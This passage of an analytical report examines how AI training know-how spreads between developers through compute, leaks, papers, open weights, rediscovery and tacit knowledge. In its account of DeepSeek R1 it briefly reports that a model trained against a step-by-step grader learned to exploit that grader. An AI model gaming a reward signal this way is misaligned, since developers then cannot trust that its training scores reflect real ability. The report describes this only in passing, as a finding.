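To measure progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, and the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. By this accounting, compute explains 77% of the earlier model's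 performance and 88% of the later one's.

The calculation mostly explains why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023, not why one company's model beats another's on the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have enormous computing power, so compute may account for much less of the few points between their models. It probably explains more of the gap between these companies and a Chinese developer with a tenth as much compute.

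The size of the effect is also uncertain. Developers of large closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so the study relies on outside estimates for them. Without those models, the top scorer in the last period is DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes about twice as much as shared progress rather than four times as much. The effect of compute is also smaller when the equation covers only the 61 larger models from major developers, with ten times the compute adding 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute would add 1.7 rather than 2.9, and shared progress would have the same effect as about 50 times the compute rather than 7.5 times. Compute is still the largest contributor to frontier progress in both cases, but by a smaller margin.

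Methods matter more for models built with little compute. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall.

### What the company effect can't show

The evidence is weakest for some of the companies whose secrets rivals probably most want. The central estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the range within two standard errors runs from about a fifth to about 600 times as efficient. The effects for Anthropic and xAI aren't statistically significant either. The effects are clearest for developers with many published models, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba.

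Some of a company's "secret sauce" may come from other companies' models. Mertens and colleagues count distillation from "teacher models" among companies' methods. Their measure of compute covers only the student's training, so the student looks very efficient even if another company paid to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. It also cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data (text written by models) can do. Microsoft's high efficiency may therefore be partly due to other companies' models.

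The study also can't show how long secrets last, because it gives each company a single average for the whole two and a half years. A company that kept one trick secret throughout could have the same average as a company that lost every trick after six months but always had a new one to replace it. Cloutier and colleagues see the field as closer to the second pattern. Changes in a company's methods over time are counted in the remainder, not in the company effect, so the company effect may understate how much secrets matter. If a secret leaks to the whole field, the resulting improvement counts as shared progress, just as it would if the company had published it.

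Finally, the data end in March 2025, before AI did much of the research. They also leave out ten reasoning models, because the study had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Including them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, although compute still matters most. Epoch AI has since noted that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Methods may therefore have become more important relative to compute since March 2025.

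### What better methods consist of

A leading developer might hold hundreds of small tricks that each slightly reduce the compute needed for training. To measure the value of such tricks, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed the improvements in a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two, and all of them together less than a factor of ten. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

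They then trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

A second improvement was a better way to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that developers should increase both equally. The mistake made little difference in small training runs, but correcting it at 2023 scale was equivalent to using about 3.7 times the compute. Together, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach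 and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

There are reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed existing models instead of training new ones, found that improvements of this kind had played a negligible part. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether extra compute improved models more in later periods, and found a small increase that could be due to chance. But their data begin after developers had widely adopted transformers, so their study could hardly have detected the effect of that switch, which was the biggest change.

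Better data is the other main candidate. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase. Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better.

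These experiments were small too, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible. A design that stops a run from breaking down on 100,000 chips adds nothing to a test on a few. Their results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because data could matter most in small runs and model design in large ones.

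If data drive most progress, rivals may catch up more easily. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) argues that open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier because they can distill good data from public models but can't distill training tricks. The short lag alone isn't enough to confirm this explanation. Developers also now spend billions of dollars a year on data, including worked examples from experts in hundreds of jobs, so an advantage in data is partly an advantage in money.

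### What a smaller rival gains from a leak

The value of a leaked method depends on how much compute the recipient has. Suppose a leader has 100 times as much training compute as its rival and discovers a method that makes its own runs eight times as efficient. In the table, the rival's original compute is 1.

| Method | Leader with the method | Rival before the leak | Rival after the leak | Leader's advantage after the leak |
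|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as efficient at any scale | 800 | 1 | 8 | 100 times |
| Eight times as efficient for the leader's runs, twice for the rival's | 800 | 1 | 2 | 400 times |

In the first case, the leak removes everything the leader gained from its discovery. In the second, the rival learns the same secret, but the leader still has four times the advantage it had before the discovery. If the rival later bought more chips, the secret would become more valuable to it.

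A leak between OpenAI and Anthropic is closer to the first case, even when the method helps only at large scale, because both companies train very large models. A leak to a Chinese developer fits the second case better, because Chinese developers have far fewer chips, partly because of American export rules. A method for filtering data might be an exception. If Patel and Han are right that filtering helps small models most, a leaked filter could help the rival more than it helps the company that invented it.

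Even the first case leaves the leader 100 times ahead in effective compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this by separating two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, which lets more developers reach any given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer achieve better performance with its existing budget. A leak can therefore spread existing capabilities widely while the developer with the most chips remains the first to reach new ones.

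This argument doesn't apply when performance has a ceiling, because the leader then has little left to gain and followers can catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers with small budgets eventually catch up anyway. Leaders could delay this considerably by keeping their methods secret, but in that model they can't prevent it as long as some progress is still shared. Neither argument gives a date, and followers could catch up far too late to matter to a company competing over the next model.

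### Compute for experiments

Developers also need chips to find out which methods work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Large experiments are hard to avoid, because some ideas work in small models but fail in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that ideas can also fail in small models but work in big ones, so a developer with few chips might test a very good idea and discard it.

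Economists disagree about how far researchers' skill can make up for a shortage of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that as computing became cheaper relative to salaries, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of their spending on staff and computing. This suggests that computing and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of about 2.6.

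But frontier models were also growing, so the price of an experiment near full size rose faster than salaries. Counting such experiments instead of raw computing power reverses the result and gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers, human or AI, achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute, so we can't tell from their data which version is right.

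*TasteVal* (2026) tests this more directly and gives some support to the first version. It had Claude Opus 5.0 do AI research at several levels of effort, and the model found larger efficiency gains when it generated more text while thinking. More thought can evidently get more out of experiments. But thinking also uses chips, so a developer that is short of chips may have to limit both thinking and experiments.

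A leak could help a follower by showing which experiments it can skip. If a rival had known everything OpenAI learned in 2024, it could in principle have trained the same models for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing bill. Followers that learn a lot from leaders should therefore use a larger share of their research computing for final training. Denain and Wu found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, which is probably an underestimate. These estimates are too uncertain, and cover too few companies, to show whether followers save much on experiments.

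Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a rival that understood a new model's methods on release day might need three months to train its own version, and in practice it would first have to run experiments to get the methods working. A leader can also copy a smaller rival's ideas, especially if the rival publishes them, and apply them with ten times the compute.

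## What do rivals learn from papers, open models and rediscovery?

A company can learn a lot about a competitor's methods by reading its papers, downloading its open-weight models, or just noticing that the competitor has made something work. None of this requires hiring the competitor's staff or breaking into its computers. The company may also find the same method by itself.

Just knowing that something works can save a lot of time. Suppose a research team has ten ideas for making a model reason better, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the team tests them in random order, it will need five and a half months on average to find the one that works. If a competitor's announcement rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to two months. The announcement also gives the team a reason to keep going after a failed test, because the team may have implemented a sound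 idea badly.

### How GPT-3 spread

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier used case studies of nine models to examine how other developers caught up with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which it shared with researchers who applied for access. DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until a year after it had the model, so anyone comparing publication dates would have thought it was 19 months behind OpenAI instead of seven.

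Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model. They hadn't realized how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. GPT-3 showed them, and they built their own. The other details OpenAI published seem to have made little difference to them. Smaller groups were short of computing power and experienced engineers, and published details helped them more:

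| What a developer can publish | Cottier's estimate of what it saves others |
|---|---|
| The result itself, and the evidence that scale works | About 6 months before anyone else would have discovered it |
| All the training settings | 8% of the computing needed to copy the model |
| Training code | 2 months for EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and 2 weeks for Meta |
| Training data, and code to prepare it | 4 weeks for EleutherAI |

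These are rough guesses, and the six months, for example, could be anywhere from one to 18. But the order makes sense, because a company that can already build large models mostly needs to know which one to build.

In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published their training process, the model's design and the settings they used. He thought it 70% likely that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less in the future. He left out espionage and leaks by staff because neither seemed to have played a part up to then.

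### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI published far less about o1, its first reasoning model, than it had about GPT-3. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model learned to work through a problem step by step, notice its mistakes and try another approach. Its scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high school students, o1 averaged 74% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%.

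OpenAI didn't explain what the training rewarded, which tasks it used or how to keep it stable. It published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the raw reasoning from users, giving "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. A rival therefore knew roughly what to research and that the potential gains were large.

DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI with being the first to improve a model by having it reason at greater length, but describes how to do this well as an open question. Other researchers had tried models that grade each step of an argument, several kinds of reinforcement learning, and programs that search through many possible lines of reasoning. None of these methods had matched o1 in general reasoning.

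DeepSeek's method was fairly simple. It took its existing model, V3, gave it problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. A second reward encouraged it to keep its reasoning separate from its answer. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the training scored each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

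Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. A common older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer should be. DeepSeek's method saves a lot of computing by doing without the second model.

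With this training alone, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the score of the first version of o1, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this by starting from a few thousand readable examples and adding further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's newer version of o1.

OpenAI's announcement had pointed to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek still had to find out several things for itself:

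- Checking only the final answer was enough. DeepSeek tried grading each step and gave up on it, partly because the model learned to exploit the grader.
- The model could learn to reason without first studying examples written by people.
- The starting model had to be large. Two smaller ones, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, kept failing to improve on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved a lot.

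The third of these shows how news of a success can help. A team that had seen two models fail might reasonably have dropped the idea if it hadn't known OpenAI had made something similar work. Guo and colleagues don't say whether knowing this is why DeepSeek persisted.

DeepSeek may also have been working on this kind of training already. It had developed its way of scoring answers in earlier work on mathematics. It also tried the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, and reached 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran this test before OpenAI announced o1 or only used a model released before then. If DeepSeek ran the test before the announcement, more of R1 came from independent rediscovery than the dates suggest.

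### Did DeepSeek also learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details.

DeepSeek answered the charge when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages V3 learned from contained text by other companies' models. Guo and colleagues add that some pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't include such text on purpose.

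Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be certain that DeepSeek was right. But other groups had tried the recipe, and their results suggested to him that it worked well enough without OpenAI's data. The test on Qwen2-Math-7B also supports this, since that model is too old to have been trained on o1's reasoning. Neither the other groups' results nor this test shows how DeepSeek trained R1, and the company hasn't published its training data. There is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's outputs to train R1, but weaker evidence that it used none.

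### What the open weights added

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with its training recipe, so other developers could use R1 to generate training data. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 examples written by R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek instead put through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. A developer that could afford only a small model would therefore gain more by training it on R1's answers than by applying R1's reinforcement learning method to it.

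A large developer would have more use for the method than for R1's answers, because the answers can't easily take it far beyond R1. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million it had spent on V3. A company that already had a strong model could afford to repeat the R1 training many times, and it could skip the approaches that DeepSeek reported as failures.

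Many researchers built on R1. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another." Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the paper's referees, told *Science News* ("A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models") that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand."

### How much do leading developers still publish?

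Outsiders know more about Google DeepMind's publication rules than about those of any other leading American AI developer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened these rules to protect its competitive edge, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the report, DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published at all. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today (excerpt in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

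DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's website. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish hundreds of papers on biology, safety and small improvements while withholding the three or four that would help a competitor most. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to how much a company reveals to competitors.

A six-month delay is long compared with the time rivals now take to catch up. If OpenAI had written a full paper on o1 and held it back for six months, R1 would have come out first. But researchers like to publish, and Fortune (2026) reported that people at Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI staff, think the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to them. The company might then lose researchers, along with what they know.

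OpenAI and Anthropic also withhold a lot, including the recipe for o1 and much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. But they publish some of what their models discover. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Competitors can learn from such a paper what a model can do, but not how to build it.

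Chinese developers, which release most of the best open-weight models, are more open on the whole. But even DeepSeek does not release its training data, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed.

### Leaders learn from followers too

So published methods now flow largely from China to the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic can read how DeepSeek trained R1, but American companies don't publish comparable accounts of how they trained their latest models, so we can't tell how much they have used the published Chinese methods.

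Ideas have also moved between American companies through published research. Google published the transformer, OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT on it, and Google's investors later worried that the company had given up its early lead. Cottier expected the leading developer to advance faster by using what others shared, and a leader can get this benefit while publishing little itself. If every developer published little, the leader would lose a source of ideas too.

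### Two companies, similar discoveries

Secrecy doesn't protect a company's lead from a competitor that makes the same discovery. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods.

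One explanation is that similar models lead researchers to similar results. The two companies' best public models are about equally strong, and their internal ones may be too. If similar models also lead to similar results in AI research, a training method that a company discovers with its model's help may not stay exclusive for long, because a competitor can ask its own model the same question. This would be a change, since Cottier thought that simultaneous discovery played little part in the spread of models like GPT-3.

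But the announcement is weak evidence for that. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are keeping the exact dates secret, so the discoveries could be days or months apart. The discoveries may not have been fully independent either. Anthropic had announced in July that its model could find new attacks on cryptography, which would have given OpenAI a good reason to look harder. And both companies routinely test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so they were searching in the same area.

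Two companies can also find the same thing more easily in cryptography than in AI research. Cryptographic weaknesses are mathematical facts, and a researcher can often check an attack by working through the mathematics or running it. Checking a new training method may require an expensive experiment, and the result may depend on the developer's own data and chips. Two AI developers could easily end up with different methods, but that would still narrow the lead if the methods were equally good.

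Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to expect secrecy to protect anyone for long. They restricted access to the findings, but they also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and pointed out that labs outside the US are also doing research. A Chinese developer would probably take longer than an American one to repeat a discovery that needs a very strong model. If its best model is six months behind, it might have to wait at least that long, and longer if the American company used an unreleased model.

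## Why can a written recipe be hard to copy?

Even DeepSeek's unusually open paper on R1 leaves out much of what the people who trained the model know. They withheld some of it, such as the training data, and they may not be able to explain other parts, such as how they could tell that a training run was going wrong.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, drew attention to knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to say how he kept his balance. The social scientists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later used this idea to define explicit and tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can express explicit knowledge in words or symbols, so they can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge hasn't been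 expressed that way, and perhaps can't be, so it is hard to pass on through documents alone.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run a gas laser above about half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

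Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. One visit often wasn't enough. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained how people could follow a laser's circuit diagram and still build one that didn't work. The diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire so long that its inductance, which resists quick changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close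 to the electrode.

Even experts didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. But another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

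Ordinary secrecy caused some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't mention anything the visitors hadn't thought to ask about. So the failures to copy the device don't prove that nobody could have written adequate instructions. Laboratories could also reinvent the device without instructions. One British and one French laboratory built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

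The delay can be much longer when the two sides have little contact. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away, about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of this delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Copying the bomb

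A frontier model takes a large organization to build, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than a laser that fits on a bench. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied how the first bomb's designers worked and how other countries followed them, and interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories.

The physicists who founded the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and much of the physics, and they expected the rest to be fairly easy. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, describes an early plan with room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Many of them worked on practical problems, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

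Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet scientists trying to copy it, asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. His team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments, and took four years, slightly longer than the original project.

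Britain needed five years to build an atomic bomb, even though it had plans and more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them helped write a manual from memory, but none knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, because none had done that job. The British also couldn't stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

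These times don't measure how hard the design was to copy, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium, and Britain had far less money than the United States. The first tests of the later national programs also all seem to have succeeded. A capable team could evidently recreate the missing skills, but it still had to do most of the work even when it had the plans.

By the late 1980s, American nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that predicted how a weapon would behave. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed judgment to decide which predictions to trust. A new designer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful. One experienced designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic." Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they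 had a reason to stress how much they learned from tests. But the few who favored a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

### What a training team knows

AI developers also depend on expensive full-scale runs whose results they can't fully predict. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written by engineers who train open models, says that research papers show only what worked and omit the late-night debugging and the loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's prediction errors).

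Lewis Tunstall, the Hugging Face engineer who refereed the R1 paper, describes a bug in tensor parallelism damaging a training run for days without being noticed. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within one layer of a model among several chips. Such a bug is hard to catch because the run may not crash. The model can keep improving, but less than it should, and someone has to suspect that something is wrong. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall adds that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper.

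Responding to a loss spike also takes judgment. The spike might come from a bad batch of text, a faulty chip or a setting that makes the model change too quickly, or it might go away by itself. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Waiting a day wastes $4.8 million if the run is broken. Going back to an earlier saved version throws away good work if the run is fine. Someone who has watched twenty large runs will probably choose better than someone who has only read about them.

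Keeping the chips working gets harder with scale. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a run on 512 chips will lose one about every three and a half days, and the staff can restart it by hand. A run on 100,000 chips will lose one about every 26 minutes. The larger run needs software that detects each failure, replaces the chip and resumes work, and it needs people who know what to do when that software fails.

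Some of this know-how is now public. Hugging Face has published a free manual of nearly 100 pages on training with many chips, based on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The largest experiments used 512 chips, so the manual is a much better guide to a medium-sized run than to a frontier one. Even a leading developer's own experience goes out of date as its runs grow. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware setup as GPT-4.

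Even a data mixture, which is just a list of percentages, can be hard to copy because the right percentages depend on the text being mixed. Training on 20% code has a different effect if the developer has removed nearly all the bad code than if it hasn't. A rival with a different collection of text would have to find its own percentages, so the useful skill is knowing how to adjust them.

Developers usually test such changes on small models first. Hugging Face says that every big model starts with a small ablation, an experiment that changes one thing and measures the effect. Some results from small models don't hold for large ones, so developers have to judge which to trust. A company that has trained several generations of models can learn by comparing its old predictions with what happened. A new company has few such comparisons, and a list of the leader's successful methods wouldn't supply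 them.

Often no single person has all this knowledge. One engineer understands the data, another knows which network faults look like software bugs, and both know whom to call when something breaks. Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group rather than to its members, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of his work. A rival that hires one person from the group gets only part of that knowledge.

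Followers catch up quickly, which seems hard to reconcile with tacit knowledge being a very high barrier. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities "spread like wildfire," and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

The followers probably had plenty of know-how of their own. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much its staff already knew. DeepSeek and Alibaba have trained many models, so they can often fill the gaps in someone else's recipe. The need for tacit knowledge should therefore hold back a new company much more than an established rival.

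The need for unwritten know-how probably also slows the spread of methods from the United States to China more than it slows their spread among American companies, whose researchers work near one another and often change employers. Chinese developers have to recreate more of the know-how by experiment, as the Soviet bomb designers did. But they can run a small training experiment in days, while the Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry first.

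### Secrets that fit in a few lines

Some important secrets don't depend on skill. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He gave no examples, and he had a reason to emphasize what a thief could gain, because he was asking the US government to help protect companies like his from industrial espionage. But the figure is plausible, since a few lines of code that cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run by a tenth would save $100 million.

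Other secrets are much longer. A complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

A secret can be long without being tacit. No one could recite a training pipeline from memory, but a thief could copy it in seconds. The table sorts some examples based on judgment rather than measurement.

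| What the developer knows | Form | What could carry it to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The design of the transformer | Compact | A paper, a phone call or someone's memory |
| That rewarding right final answers is enough to teach reasoning | Compact | A paper or one sentence at a party |
| How to divide computing between a bigger model and more text | Compact | A paper or a conversation |
| The percentages in a data mixture | Compact, but suited to one collection of text | A document or someone's memory |
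| A complete training pipeline | Long, but written down | A copy of the code |
| How to keep 100,000 chips working together | Partly code, partly tacit | The code and several of the people who run it |
| Whether a loss spike is harmless | Mostly tacit | Someone who has handled many of them |
| Which small result will hold at scale | Mostly tacit | Experienced people, ideally with records of past experiments |

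Amodei's remark is consistent with the engineers' accounts. A few lines of code can take hundreds of experiments to find, and a rival that obtains them skips that work. But the rival still has to fit the lines into its own system and notice if they don't work there. OpenAI could probably use a few such lines from Anthropic within weeks. A startup that had never completed a large training run might get little from them until it had learned to keep a run stable.

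### When AI does the research

AI agents could turn a lot of tacit knowledge into files. An engineer who fixes a failed run may only tell a few colleagues how, while an agent can leave a log of every command it tried and what happened. Thousands of such logs would contain many of the failures that papers omit. A rival that obtained them could have its own model read them, or train a model on them. How likely a rival is to obtain them depends on the developer's security.

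This argument is inferred from how agents work, and the weapons laboratories' experience is a reason to doubt that logs would be enough. Their designers had a million lines of code and past test results, but still relied on judgment they couldn't write down. A log shows which settings an agent changed, but it may not show why the agent left others alone.

A follower might instead get the judgment from a model. In Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, OpenAI describes an agent that reviews proposed changes to code. It found problems that some of the company's best reviewers would have needed hours of thought to catch. Employees came to rely on the agent as a safety net and were upset when it broke. This is some evidence that a model can supply skill that used to require an expert, though reviewing code is a narrower job than deciding whether a training run is healthy.

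Earlier followers could buy equipment but not skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces, a press for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and other equipment for its bomb program. MacKenzie reports that it still lacked skilled people and hadn't finished a practical design. Unlike a furnace, an AI model can do some of the skilled work itself. If models become good at diagnosing training runs, a company with few experienced engineers could buy access to one or download an open-weight model, and established companies would lose much of their advantage in know-how. However, the leader could keep its best model internal, leaving followers to diagnose their runs with a weaker one.

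A leading developer could also make its know-how harder to take to a competitor. Suppose it trains an internal model on ten years of its own experiments, code and messages. The model might learn to recognize a failing run the way a person recognizes a face, without being able to list the signs. An engineer who left could describe what the model was good at but couldn't take that skill with them.

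The staff might also stop learning the skill themselves. When the United States paused nuclear tests for three years from 1958, designers came to depend more on their computer programs. One of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi that young people "really believe" the calculations once the experienced people have left. If AI researchers came to depend on an internal model like this, a rival that hired them would learn less from them than it does today.

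Such a model would have tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because it would have knowledge it couldn't put into words. But it wouldn't fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, because anyone with the weights file could copy that knowledge exactly, as no spy could have copied a bomb designer's judgment. The developer would lose less know-how when people left and much more if someone stole the file. Hiring would spread less know-how among American companies, while a Chinese developer that obtained the weights could skip much of the slow work of building up the same experience.

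## What do people carry when they move between developers?

An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has to leave the code behind but keeps what they learned on the job. Some of that knowledge still legally belongs to the old employer, even though the employer cannot take it back.

### What a departing researcher may take

Under American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who takes it by improper means or who uses it knowing it was taken that way. A person's general skills aren't trade secrets, no matter how secretive the company where they learned them.

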